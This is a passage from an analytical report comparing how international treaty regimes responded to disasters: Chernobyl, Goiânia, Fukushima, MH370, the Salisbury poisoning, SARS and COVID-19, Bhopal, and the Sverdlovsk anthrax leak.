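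| Subject | Guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Conventions of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents to report | Releases that have crossed or might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | Nearly the same test, with the same phrase |
| Information to give | Seven groups of facts, including the release, the weather and protective measures | All seven, plus the known or assumed cause and the predicted behaviour of the release |
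| Practical trigger for a warning | An alert to authorities outside the plant, if the emergency planning zone extends across the border | None |
| Use of the information | Recipients should keep it confidential | Recipients may use it freely unless the sender gave it in confidence |
| Joint planning | Joint review of plans, exercises, compatible protective measures, possible evacuation across borders | Optional agreements between states |
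| Control of foreign teams | Requesting state has overall control; the team keeps its own leader | The same |
| Cost of assistance | Requesting state pays unless the two agree otherwise | Helper may offer aid free; otherwise the requesting state pays |
| Claims arising from assistance | Requesting state protects the helper from liability | The same, except for wilful misconduct; states may opt out |
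| Disputes | Consultation, then arbitration | Consultation, then arbitration or the International Court of Justice; states may opt out |

Of the two conventions, the assistance convention follows its model more closely. Nine sections of INFCIRC/310, from the control of foreign teams to the settlement of disputes, reappear in largely the same order in Articles 3 to 13, and some phrases are almost unchanged. However, the negotiators dropped a recommendation that countries prepare joint contingency plans.

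The negotiators cut more from INFCIRC/321. They kept its list of information to send during an emergency and its requirement for contact points that can be reached day and night, but dropped most of its chapter on integrated planning. Iran proposed at least mentioning advance planning for emergencies among the agreements that states might make, but withdrew the proposal when the United States objected. The notification convention also required the IAEA, as the guidelines had not, to pass a warning on at once to its members, the treaty's parties and other states that might be affected.

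Argentina complained that the notification draft did not reflect all the recommendations of INFCIRC/321, and asked technical committees to keep working on reportable events and integrated planning. It also regretted the removal of an article requiring affected states to send the Agency their own contamination measurements, which would have let others follow the radioactive cloud as it moved.

Having drafts ready clearly saved time, since the experts needed only four weeks, but it did not determine what governments would accept. The negotiators turned the parts of the guidelines on what a state should do after an accident into law. They mostly left out the parts that required neighbours to reveal their plans and prepare together beforehand.

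### What the two treaties leave out

A state that has a nuclear accident with possible effects abroad must notify the affected states and the IAEA "forthwith", and then promptly supply the details it has. The duty covers both civilian and military reactors, as well as fuel plants, waste, transport and several uses of radioactive sources. Under the assistance convention, a party that receives a request must quickly decide and say whether it can help, but it may refuse. Parties must also tell the IAEA, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts and equipment they could make available.

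Neither treaty contains rules for preventing accidents or obliges the state where an accident began to compensate its neighbours. Austria called liability a particularly urgent question. Luxembourg disliked the idea that a country responsible for an accident could send help to a contaminated neighbour and then charge for it, and its expert thought his government very unlikely to sign the assistance convention. Watanabe's August 1987 lists of states that had signed or ratified each convention include Luxembourg for notification but not for assistance, and omit Argentina for both.

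The hardest dispute was over nuclear weapons. Many delegations wanted a duty to report every accident that could spread radiation abroad, whatever its source. Of the five nuclear-weapon states, China, France and Britain accepted this broad duty, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not. The American expert argued that accidents with weapons and weapons tests did not pose a large enough hazard to public health, and cited national security. India replied that if such accidents were as unlikely as the nuclear powers claimed, those powers would have almost nothing to report and no reason to object.

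Until the day before the closing session, the American expert had instructions to oppose even an implicit reference to weapons. He then accepted Article 3, which says that states "may notify" accidents outside the convention's scope. India criticised the meeting as "faint-hearted" but did not block consensus, and Italy reserved its position. *International Atomic Energy Agency* (2017), a note Szasz wrote in 1986 for International Legal Materials, records that all five nuclear powers stated that they would voluntarily apply the convention to all their nuclear activities. The two largest nuclear powers had therefore accepted only a voluntary rule on weapons, the subject on which they had most to lose from binding rules.

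The text also leaves the state that had the accident to judge whether another country might be affected, and whether the effects could be of "radiological safety significance", a phrase nobody had defined. Switzerland proposed that a government should have to warn others whenever it took measures to protect its own population. The Dutch expert said he understood the draft to imply something similar, but would have preferred to see it in the text. The convention leaves a government some room to play down an accident, as the Soviet government did in 1986. But after 1986, a party that stayed silent about an accident that clearly threatened other parties would be breaking a treaty.

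### Why the conventions took effect so quickly

The notification convention entered into force a month after its adoption because it needed the consent of only three states, which could give it by signature alone, without ratification. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so on the day of adoption, according to the United Nations Treaty Series (1986). Under the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), the thirty-day wait before entry into force ran from that date. When the convention took effect, it bound only those three states, not the Soviet Union. Other governments could promise to apply it provisionally while they completed their own procedures.

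Argentina worried about the low threshold for entry into force, but a treaty about warnings loses little by starting with few members, since each new party takes on a duty that helps the others. By August 1987, 68 states had signed or ratified the treaty, but this count included signatures that still required ratification, so it does not show how many states were bound.

Treaties under IAEA auspices had moved much more slowly before 1986. The Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage, which covers compensation by plant operators, was adopted in 1963 and entered into force in 1977. States adopted a convention on protecting nuclear material against theft in 1979, and it took effect in February 1987. That convention came out of an international review conference rather than an accident. The disaster helped speed up the process in 1986, but so did the decision to write a treaty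 that could take effect once three states had agreed to be bound by it.

### A slower treaty on reactor safety

States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty on the safety of reactors themselves, only in June 1994, more than eight years after Chernobyl. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and western governments were worried about the Soviet-designed reactors still running in eastern Europe. The convention entered into force in October 1996.

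Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety must have a regulator, license their plants, assess the safety of those plants and prepare for emergencies. These duties are general, and each government decides how to apply them. The preamble describes a commitment to basic safety principles rather than detailed standards. The convention requires all "reasonably practicable" improvements to plants that already existed when a state joined, urgently where necessary. If a plant cannot be upgraded, the state should plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible, but it may consider its energy needs and the social and economic effects.

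Under the convention, governments report to each other at regular review meetings and answer questions about their reports. No inspectors enforce it, and a poor report carries no penalty. Chernobyl contributed to two kinds of binding rules. Those on a state's duties to its neighbours after an accident were agreed quickly, while those on how it should run its own nuclear industry took longer and were loosely worded.

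### Goiânia

In September 1987, two men looking for scrap metal in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took part of a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic. It contained caesium-137, a highly radioactive material. They and a scrap dealer opened it, and people shared the glowing powder with friends and relatives. Four people died, and tests found contamination on or in about 250.

The new conventions only partly fitted the Goiânia accident. The notification convention covers radioactive sources for medical use, but it requires a warning only if a release might cross a border and have significant effects there, and the contamination at Goiânia stayed in Brazil. The assistance convention covers any "radiological emergency", whether or not it crosses a border. Neither convention deals with the cause of the deaths, which was that nobody kept control of a dangerous source after the clinic moved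 out.

IAEA members later addressed that failure in the Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources. They agreed on a first version in 2000 and a stronger one in 2003. Under the code, governments should license powerful sources, keep a national register of them and plan for their disposal. States can tell the IAEA in writing that they intend to follow the code, but doing so does not make it legally binding.

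The code can hardly be called a direct response to Goiânia, because other accidents with lost sources had happened in the meantime, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 governments feared that terrorists might use such material in a bomb. But the case does show that a deadly accident within the IAEA's field could fail to produce binding rules promptly, even one year after its members had written two treaties in five months. The deaths and contamination were confined to one country, and effective rules would have had to cover hospitals and factories all over the world.

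### Fukushima and the Swiss amendment

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the reactor cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Three cores melted, and more than 100,000 people left their homes. Instruments detected traces of radioactive material in many countries, and contaminated water reached the Pacific, but the serious contamination on land was in Japan.

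The IAEA's members responded about as quickly as they had in 1986. The Board approved an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety in September 2011, six months after the accident, and the General Conference endorsed it. The plan called on states to check their plants against extreme natural events, invite more international reviews and strengthen their regulators. The organization could still bring governments together to agree on a text, but this time they chose a plan of entirely voluntary measures instead of a treaty.

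Switzerland proposed a binding addition to Article 18 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers design and construction. Plants would have to be designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination outside the site. The same objectives would apply to existing plants, to identify and carry out safety improvements. In 2014 the parties voted to send the proposal to a diplomatic conference, which met in Vienna on 9 February 2015.

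The conference could not reach consensus on the amendment. Press reports beforehand had named the United States and Russia as leading opponents, while many European governments supported Switzerland. The United States objected partly because ratification would take years, and in the meantime some parties would be under the new rule and others under the old one. American officials preferred to improve how parties used the existing convention.

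Cost was probably the other reason. Designers of new reactors can include equipment to contain a melted core, but adding comparable protection to a plant built in the 1970s may be very expensive or impossible. The United States had the world's largest fleet of reactors, most of them old. Russia's reasons are less clear from the public record, though it also operated many older plants. Switzerland's supporters could answer that old reactors were the ones that needed the rule, and that Fukushima's reactors had been old.

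The conference unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead of the amendment. Its principles for new plants are close to the Swiss wording. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". Parties agreed to discuss their progress in their reports under the convention. The declaration created no new legal duty, but governments could question each other at review meetings about whether they had met its expectations.

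The European Union had meanwhile gone further in July 2014, when it amended its nuclear safety directive to include an objective much like Switzerland's. The objective applies in full to new plants and serves as a reference for reasonably practicable improvements to older ones. As with the Stockholm Agreement on ferries, governments that wanted a stricter rule made one among themselves. So Fukushima did contribute to binding international rules, but only where a regional organization already had the power to make them.

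### What differed between the accidents

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Goiânia | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm abroad | None | Contamination across much of Europe | None | Traces on land; releases into the Pacific |
| Gap in binding law | No general duty to warn or respond to requests for help, but the accident did not expose the gap | The same gap, now exposed | No specific treaty on control of radioactive sources | General duties existed; states disagreed about stricter ones |
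| Text available | Model agreements from 1967 | Guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | General radiation standards | IAEA safety standards and a short Swiss proposal |
| Likely cost of a binding rule | Low | Low, except for weapons | Controls on sources in many industries | Possibly expensive work on old reactors |
| Result | Guidelines after nearly five and six years | Two treaties after five months | Code after 13 years | Action plan after six months; declaration after four years |

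The most useful comparison is between Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. The law had the same gap before both accidents, and the IAEA already had model agreements each time. But after Chernobyl, Europeans found radioactive material on their own territory and learned about its source too late. Harm across borders gave many governments a direct interest in a rule, and the Soviet silence showed them which rule was missing. Four accidents are too few to prove this, and Gorbachev's wish for an agreement may also have mattered.

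The burden a rule places on states explains more about why Fukushima led to no new treaty. In 1986 Brazil's expert welcomed the two conventions' lack of financial implications, and states gave up little by promising to report future accidents. The Swiss amendment, by contrast, could have required spending on reactors that were already running. The 1986 negotiations also suggest that this burden matters, because the same governments, responding to the same disaster, accepted a duty to report reactor accidents but refused a duty to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

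Existing drafts seem to explain how quickly states can write a treaty better than whether they are willing to accept one. Such drafts let the experts of 1986 finish in four weeks, but the Swiss proposal was only two sentences long and did not need years of drafting.

The amendment procedure made Switzerland's task harder. The Convention on Nuclear Safety had about 77 parties in 2015, so without consensus, an amendment needed about 52 votes to be adopted and about 58 ratifications to enter into force. Even then, it would have bound only the states that ratified it, which supported the American warning about a divided regime. Under tacit acceptance, which SOLAS uses for its technical parts, the amendment would have entered into force unless enough states objected.

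An easier amendment procedure would not have been enough unless states wanted to use it. Two-thirds of all parties to the notification convention must vote for an amendment to adopt it, but only three of them must then consent for it to enter into force. States could have used this procedure after Fukushima to define the threshold for a warning, which Switzerland and others had criticised since 1986, but they did not.

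## How do air, chemical weapons and health rules change after a disaster?

Unlike the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the treaties on aviation, chemical weapons and part of international health law have procedures that count a state's silence as consent. If ratification were the main obstacle after a disaster, these fields should respond much faster than nuclear power did after Fukushima. The treaties' members adopted binding rules after a lost airliner, a poisoning and an epidemic, but never within a year. Much of the delay came before the vote, or from deadlines the members had chosen.

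### A missing airliner

On 8 March 2014 Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared between Kuala Lumpur and Beijing with 239 people on board. Its transponder, which identifies the aircraft to air traffic controllers, stopped transmitting within an hour of take-off. Radar records and satellite signals later indicated that the Boeing 777 had turned back and flown on for hours, probably to the southern Indian Ocean. A seabed search that lasted until 2017 did not find the aircraft.

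No ICAO standard at the time required airlines to track aircraft throughout a flight. Two months after the disappearance, ICAO called government and industry experts to a special meeting in Montreal. According to ICAO, they decided that airlines should move faster towards global tracking. They also began work on the Global Aeronautical Distress and Safety System (GADSS), a plan with separate arrangements for normal flight, abnormal situations and distress.

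ICAO's members began with the easiest part, tracking aircraft in normal flight. On 3 February 2015 a safety conference with more than 850 participants recommended a standard under which airlines would receive an aircraft's position at least every 15 minutes. ICAO (2015) announced that airlines could use any technology they thought suitable, and that member states would receive the text for comment within the month under an expedited process. ICAO's 36-state Council adopted the standard late that year, about 20 months after the disappearance. It applied from 8 November 2018.

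Airlines therefore had about three years to prepare for a rule that required little new equipment. Most airliners already had satellite communications that met the standard, according to Aviation Week's *ICAO Postpones Distress Tracking Mandate*, and ICAO had organized a trial in the Asia-Pacific region using existing technology.

A report every 15 minutes still leaves a large area to search. An airliner flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 225 kilometres in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 159,000 square kilometres around its last reported position. With a report every minute, the circle shrinks to about 700 square kilometres. Ordinary tracking also fails if someone switches off the equipment or it loses power, and MH370's transponder had stopped early in the flight. ICAO's members therefore wanted a system that would transmit automatically, at least once a minute,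 when an aircraft was in distress.

### Why Air France 447 had not been enough

Air France flight 447 (AF447) had crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers needed nearly two years to find the wreck and its flight recorders. In a later ICAO working paper, the United States named both AF447 and MH370 as examples of the problem GADSS was meant to solve, and Aviation Week also traces the system to both accidents. But ICAO held its special meeting only after MH370 disappeared.

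The AF447 crash did lead to some rule changes. French investigators recommended that the underwater beacons on flight recorders transmit for 90 days instead of 30, and ICAO's members later adopted this with a 2018 deadline. The investigators also wanted a study of whether aircraft should regularly transmit basic flight data. The longer-lasting beacons help searchers find a wreck on the seabed once they know roughly where to look, but they do not track an aircraft in flight.

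Differences between the two accidents may explain why the responses differed. AF447 had sent its airline a position shortly before the crash, and ships recovered floating debris within days, so the remaining problem seemed to be finding the recorders in deep water. After MH370 disappeared, searchers began in the wrong sea, and governments could not tell relatives which ocean the aircraft had reached. A second loss within five years also made it harder to treat the first as a freak event. These explanations are inferences, and cheaper satellite services may also have mattered. But ICAO had the same Council and power to adopt standards in 2009 as in 2014, so neither can account for the change.

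### A deadline that moved twice

ICAO's Council adopted the one-minute distress standard in 2016, either in March, according to ICAO's history of aircraft tracking, or on 10 May, according to a later ICAO letter to governments. The amendment became applicable that November, but it covered only aeroplanes with a maximum take-off mass above 27,000 kilograms that received their first certificate of airworthiness on or after 1 January 2021.

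In 2019 Australia, supported by New Zealand and South Africa, warned ICAO's Assembly that companies still had to develop, test and certify the equipment. It also said states and industry knew too little about the plan, and asked ICAO to find out whether they would be ready. After a survey and further consultations, the Council postponed the date to 2023. Industry sources told Aviation Week that Boeing and Airbus had lobbied regulators for more time to change their production lines.

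National governments were also late. In May 2020 a spokesman for the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, told Aviation Today (2020) that no state in a recent survey had enacted specific rules on distress tracking. In December 2015 the European Union had adopted its own requirement to locate aircraft in distress, but its aviation safety agency was still consulting on the technical specifications in 2020. ICAO later attributed the first postponement partly to the lack of detailed certification requirements from states. Without those requirements, manufacturers could hardly get equipment approved.

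The COVID-19 pandemic led to a second delay, described in ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 48 to Annex 6, Part I* (2022). IATA and the manufacturers' association asked for two more years. Up to 1,050 aircraft built without the equipment were waiting for delivery, and the industry estimated that fitting it to such aircraft would cost $175 million to $262 million. Search-and-rescue services wanted to keep the planned number of equipped aircraft. ICAO's technical commission also considered how the public would see another delay so long after the accidents.

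Under the compromise, the standard covers aircraft that receive their first certificate from 1 January 2024, and their operators had until 1 January 2025 to install the system. The Council adopted this on 18 July 2022, and it took effect four months later. The members used ICAO's fast "urgent action" procedure to relieve manufacturers and airlines of a duty that was about to begin. *Opinion No 05/2022* (2022), by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, proposed moving the European dates to match.

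Some manufacturers missed the 2025 date too, because they had not finished certifying the equipment. This time ICAO did not change the standard. Its bulletin *Status of Contracting States' Implementation of Standards* (2024), sent out five days before the deadline, acknowledged that some states were granting exemptions but confirmed both dates. ICAO's current advice on the rule, *ADS Guidance*, gives the same dates. The distress standard therefore began to apply almost eleven years after the loss of MH370, and it does not require airlines to fit the system to older aircraft, such as the other Boeing 777s already in service in 2014.

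### When a state does not apply an aviation standard

ICAO describes its standards as having "conditional binding force", because states can notify it of differences. Disapproving of an amendment does not count as notification, so a government that opposes a standard and loses must still tell ICAO separately if it will not comply.

A state must notify ICAO of a difference if its rule is stricter or weaker than ICAO's, if it uses another method, or if it has no rule. A government with no national regulation on distress tracking should therefore report that as a difference. A state does not have to report a difference if the standard concerns something that does not happen in its territory, such as designing aircraft.

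The records are incomplete. ICAO's Assembly and Council have repeatedly complained that notifications are late or out of date, so a state that has filed nothing may be complying or may have failed to report that it is not.

ICAO audits national aviation authorities and publishes the results, but it cannot fine a government. The stronger pressure comes from other states. A state can refuse to recognise a foreign certificate of airworthiness if the requirements behind it fall below ICAO's minimum standards, and the United States and the European Union restrict airlines from countries whose supervision they consider inadequate. This pressure works best against a country that has fallen behind the rest. It works much less well when the world's main manufacturers are late, because a government that turned away their new aircraft would mostly hurt its own airlines. In its bulletin on distress tracking,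 ICAO only reminded the states that had granted exemptions to report how their rules differed from its standard.

### The Salisbury poisoning

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the English city of Salisbury. Someone had poisoned them with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after contact with a discarded container of the poison. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the standing organization that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, confirmed Britain's identification of the substance.

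The convention already prohibited the attack, because it bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon. But Novichoks were not on Schedule 1, the strictest of the convention's three lists of chemicals. States may make or keep Schedule 1 chemicals only in small quantities and for a few purposes, such as medical research and protection against chemical weapons. States must also declare the facilities that produce these chemicals and admit inspectors. Leaving Novichoks off the list made it harder for the OPCW to check whether anyone was producing them.

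The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding them on 16 October 2018, as OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records. Russia opposed this and made its own proposal, which included several other groups of chemicals. In January 2019 the OPCW's Executive Council recommended the western proposal, and later declined to recommend the Russian one.

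States had 90 days to object. On 9 April, Russia objected to the decision on the western proposal and Burundi objected to the decision on Russia's proposal, according to CBW Events (2019), a reporting service that follows meetings on chemical and biological weapons. The objections sent both proposals to the annual conference of all parties in November. If nobody had objected, the Novichok listing would have become binding in about October 2019, roughly eight months earlier than it did.

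Russia could delay the change but not veto it. If the conference failed to reach consensus, the convention allowed it to decide matters of substance, including these proposals, by a two-thirds majority. Russia then offered to revise the most disputed part of its own text, and the United States and Britain reacted favourably. On 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus, as OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirms. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* links Russia's change of position to the acceptance of its alternative. The possibility of a vote probably also helped, since Russia could have lost on both proposals.

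The Chemical Weapons Convention had been in force since 1997, but these were the first changes to its annex on chemicals, according to China Daily's *Chemical Weapons Convention Annex to be amended for 1st time* (2019). They took effect on 7 June 2020 for all 193 parties, including Russia. Because no party could opt out, Russia had more reason to bargain, and the others had reason to make concessions if they wanted its cooperation.

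The Salisbury poisoning killed one person. Sarin had killed hundreds in Syria in 2013, but it had been on Schedule 1 from the beginning, so those deaths did not reveal a gap in the list. Salisbury did, and members wrote a new rule in response, as happened after Chernobyl. The rule also required little change from most of them, because few countries had any legitimate reason to handle the newly listed chemicals.

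### Health rules that bind unless a state refuses

The International Health Regulations are the main rules that WHO's members have adopted under its opt-out procedure. They set out how governments must detect and report outbreaks, and they limit the restrictions governments may place on travellers and trade. WHO's Health Assembly adopted the first version in 1951, under another name. By the end of the century the Regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

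Members had agreed in 1995 that this was out of date, but their revision went slowly. In late 2002 a new disease, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), began to spread from southern China. It reached more than two dozen countries and killed nearly 800 people. The Regulations did not require China to report it, and for months China disclosed little.

The Assembly adopted the revised Regulations on 23 May 2005, and they entered into force on 15 June 2007, according to the Bahrain Ministry of Health's *International Health Regulations (2005)*. They cover any event that could spread disease across borders, whatever the cause. WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", the main form of international alert, and can then recommend measures to governments. States had until June 2012 to build the laboratories and surveillance systems that the Regulations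 require, and most missed that deadline.

After 2005, neither the member states nor WHO's staff wanted to reopen the International Health Regulations, because they did not know where a new negotiation would end. Members made only one amendment before the COVID-19 pandemic, a technical change in 2014 on yellow fever vaccination, even though the amendment procedure was easy to use and several epidemics had tested the Regulations.

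In January 2022, two years after WHO had declared COVID-19 an emergency, the United States submitted a broad package of amendments. That May the Assembly could agree only to shorten the timetable for future changes. An amendment would enter into force 12 months after the Director-General notified states of it, instead of 24, and states would have 10 months to reject it, instead of 18. The shorter timetable took effect on 31 May 2024.

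One day later, on the last day of its annual session, the Assembly adopted the main amendments by consensus. Governments had submitted more than 300 proposals, but only a fraction made it into the final text. The amendments create a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency" and require each state to name a national authority for the Regulations. They also set up a committee of states to discuss how the Regulations are working, but it cannot enforce them. Developing countries had asked for a new fund but got a mechanism to coordinate existing money instead.

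The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025, but eleven states had rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven of these governments said they needed parliamentary approval first and would withdraw their rejections once they had it. The ten-month limit probably made this problem worse, because the faster procedure members had adopted left some parliaments too little time to consent.

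WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization*, a presentation prepared after December 2025, lists the amendments as in force for 184 of the 197 parties. Germany no longer appears among the states where they are not in force. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected the shorter timetable of 2022 and kept the old one, so the amendments were due to take effect there only in September 2026. Different versions of the Regulations now bind different states, and it is unclear what a "pandemic emergency" would mean for a government that has not accepted the term.

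### The United States' rejection

The United States had started the amendment process in 2022, but under a new administration it rejected the resulting amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. The US Department of Health and Human Services claimed in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) that the amended text would let WHO "order global lockdowns". The Regulations do not support this claim, since they define the Director-General's recommendations as non-binding advice. In a joint statement, the health secretary and the secretary of state also called the wording vague and complained that the public had had too little say.

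HHS also pointed out that the amendments would have bound the United States even after it left WHO. A state can be a party to the Regulations without being a WHO member, so the new text would have applied unless the United States objected. The country completed its withdrawal from WHO in January 2026, as The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* reported. WHO still counts it as a party to the Regulations, but under the earlier version.

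### A pandemic treaty that nobody can sign

WHO's members negotiated a separate treaty at the same time. More than twenty heads of government called for one in March 2021, and the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. Unlike the Regulations, it is a convention, and needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. The United States left the negotiations in January 2025.

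The members adopted the agreement without settling its most disputed part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under the annex, governments would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and companies that use them would share the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. During a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their production available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation. Developing countries had seen wealthy countries buy up the first COVID-19 vaccines and did not want to give away samples without firm promises in return.

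Members had hoped to finish the annex by May 2026 but needed more time. States cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is complete, according to a WHO statement reprinted in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). In September delegates were still discussing what a government must do when it detects a dangerous pathogen, which laboratories and databases should take part, and even how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) that some delegations saw no reason to hurry, given what was at stake.

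Negotiators ended a ninth round on 13 November 2026 without a finished text, though they said they had made significant progress. They planned three more rounds, in January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave the Assembly of May 2027 as the new target. In December 2026, nineteen months after the agreement was adopted, the annex was still unfinished and the agreement bound no state. The amendments to the Regulations had bound most of the world within sixteen months of their adoption.

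The comparison is useful because both texts came from the same organization's response to the same pandemic, but they differ in more than procedure. The agreement contains the bargain that was hardest to reach, and WHO may adopt regulations on only five subjects. The amended Regulations mention access to vaccines and medicines, but they assign most of the work to WHO and make states' duties depend on national law and available resources. Governments may have let these duties take effect without ratification because the duties were weak. The opt-out procedure also did not speed up the negotiations, since more than four years passed between the declaration of the emergency and the adoption of the amendments.

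The table shows months since each disaster, rounded to the nearest month. The count starts from WHO's global alert of 12 March 2003 for SARS, and from its declaration of an emergency on 30 January 2020 for COVID-19.

| Rule and disaster | Proposal | Adoption | Entry into force | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute aircraft tracking (MH370) | 11 | 20 | 56 | 56 |
| One-minute distress tracking (MH370) | 2, as part of a general plan | 24 or 26 | 32 | 130, for new aircraft |
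| Changes to Schedule 1 (Salisbury) | 7 | 21 | 27 | 27 |
| Revised Health Regulations (SARS) | Revision began before the outbreak | 26 | 51 | 51; national capacities due after 111 |
| 2024 amendments to the Regulations (COVID-19) | 24 | 52 | 68 | 68, except for states that rejected them or kept the old timetable |
| Pandemic Agreement (COVID-19) | 14 | 64 | Not yet open for signature after 82 | None |

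## What follows disasters where no rule-making body exists?

When an airliner disappeared or a new disease spread, governments knew which organization to take their proposals to and what majority they needed. Industrial chemicals, biological weapons, cyberattacks and mine waste dams have no standing organization that can change binding rules for the whole field. Governments took disasters in all four fields seriously, and each field has an international body that covers part of it.

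Governments could find little help in general disaster law, which Aronsson-Storrier and da Costa (2017), in *Regulating disasters*, describe as a patchwork of agreements on particular fields. In 1927 states founded the International Relief Union to deal with disasters of every kind, but it acted in only two before it dissolved in 1967. In 2016 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, recommended a treaty on protecting people in disasters, and some governments rejected the idea. The UN General Assembly decided in December 2024 to negotiate such a treaty by the end of 2027. But the Commission's draft mostly concerns relief and would not set rules for running chemical plants or laboratories.

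### Bhopal and the Rhine

Shortly after midnight on 3 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous gas, escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. India's official count of the dead eventually passed 5,000, and campaigners put the toll several times higher. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the firm that ran the plant.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, was the organization closest to the problem. Its members adopt conventions at an annual conference, where employers and trade unions vote alongside governments. But its mandate is the safety of workers, and most of the people who died at Bhopal lived near the plant rather than working in it. Each ILO convention also binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments must put a new convention before their parliament or another competent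 authority, usually within a year, but that authority may decline to approve it.

The ILO first issued advice, publishing a manual on controlling major hazards in 1988 and a code of practice in 1991, cited in the preamble to the International Labour Organization's *C174 Prevention of Major Industrial Accidents Convention, 1993* (1993). The ILO's conference adopted that convention in June 1993, eight and a half years after Bhopal. It requires companies to identify dangerous installations, report them to the authorities, and prepare safety reports and emergency plans. Governments must have a policy for keeping such plants away from homes and must make sure people nearby know what to do in an accident. A state that has banned a substance or process because it might cause a major accident must make that information available to countries that import it.

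The convention needed only two ratifications to come into force, which it did a year after the second. UK Parliament's *Convention concerning the Prevention of Major Industrial Accidents*, a treaty record, lists Sweden's ratification in December 1994 and Armenia's in January 1996. Since then, only about 20 of the ILO's 187 members have joined. India ratified in 2008, and the United States has not. The convention is binding law, but it has no practical effect on most of the world's chemical plants.

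The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, acted sooner. It already had a directive on major chemical accidents, adopted after a dioxin leak at Seveso, Italy, in 1976. In March 1987 it lowered the threshold quantities at which several toxic gases, including methyl isocyanate, became subject to the strictest duties. The change bound all twelve member states without separate ratification.

By then Europe had suffered its own chemical disaster. On 1 November 1986 a warehouse belonging to the Swiss company Sandoz caught fire near Basel. Water from the fire hoses washed tonnes of pesticides into the Rhine, killing eels for about 400 kilometres downstream and forcing waterworks to stop drawing from the river. The Community amended its directive again in November 1988 to cover more storage sites.

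The Rhine had a standing international commission on pollution. Ministers from the states along the river met within two weeks of the fire, and in October 1987 they adopted the Rhine Action Programme, which set targets for cutting discharges and for bringing salmon back by 2000. The programme was a political commitment with no legal force.

In March 1992, members of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a regional body that also includes North America and Central Asia, adopted a binding treaty called the Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents. A party must tell its neighbours about plants whose accidents could harm them, consult them about where to build new ones, and warn them when something goes wrong. The convention entered into force in April 2000 and has about 40 parties, nearly all European. It would not have applied to Bhopal, because the gas stayed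 in India.

The Sandoz accident happened six months after Chernobyl. Both accidents spread pollution across European borders, and neighbouring countries complained that they were warned late. States adopted two nuclear treaties five months after Chernobyl, but took more than five years after Sandoz to adopt one on industrial accidents. The nuclear negotiators already had a specialised organization and guidelines they could turn into law. UNECE, where the industrial accidents treaty was negotiated, had existed since 1947, but its members began drafting only after a European conference recommended it in 1989. This is some evidence that a specialised organization helps. However, Chernobyl alarmed many more governments, the Rhine states already had a way to warn each other about pollution, and the UNECE treaty required far more than warnings.

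### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents for hostile purposes. It provides for no organization and no inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Soviet Union was one of the five countries with a veto on the Council.

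In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax. Reports reached the Western press that autumn and winter. On 17 March 1980, while the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention were holding their first Review Conference in Geneva, the United States asked Moscow for an explanation. The Soviet government replied that people had eaten contaminated meat, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State* (1980). The Soviet government also said the outbreak had nothing to do with the convention and accused the United States of trying to discredit the treaty during the conference.

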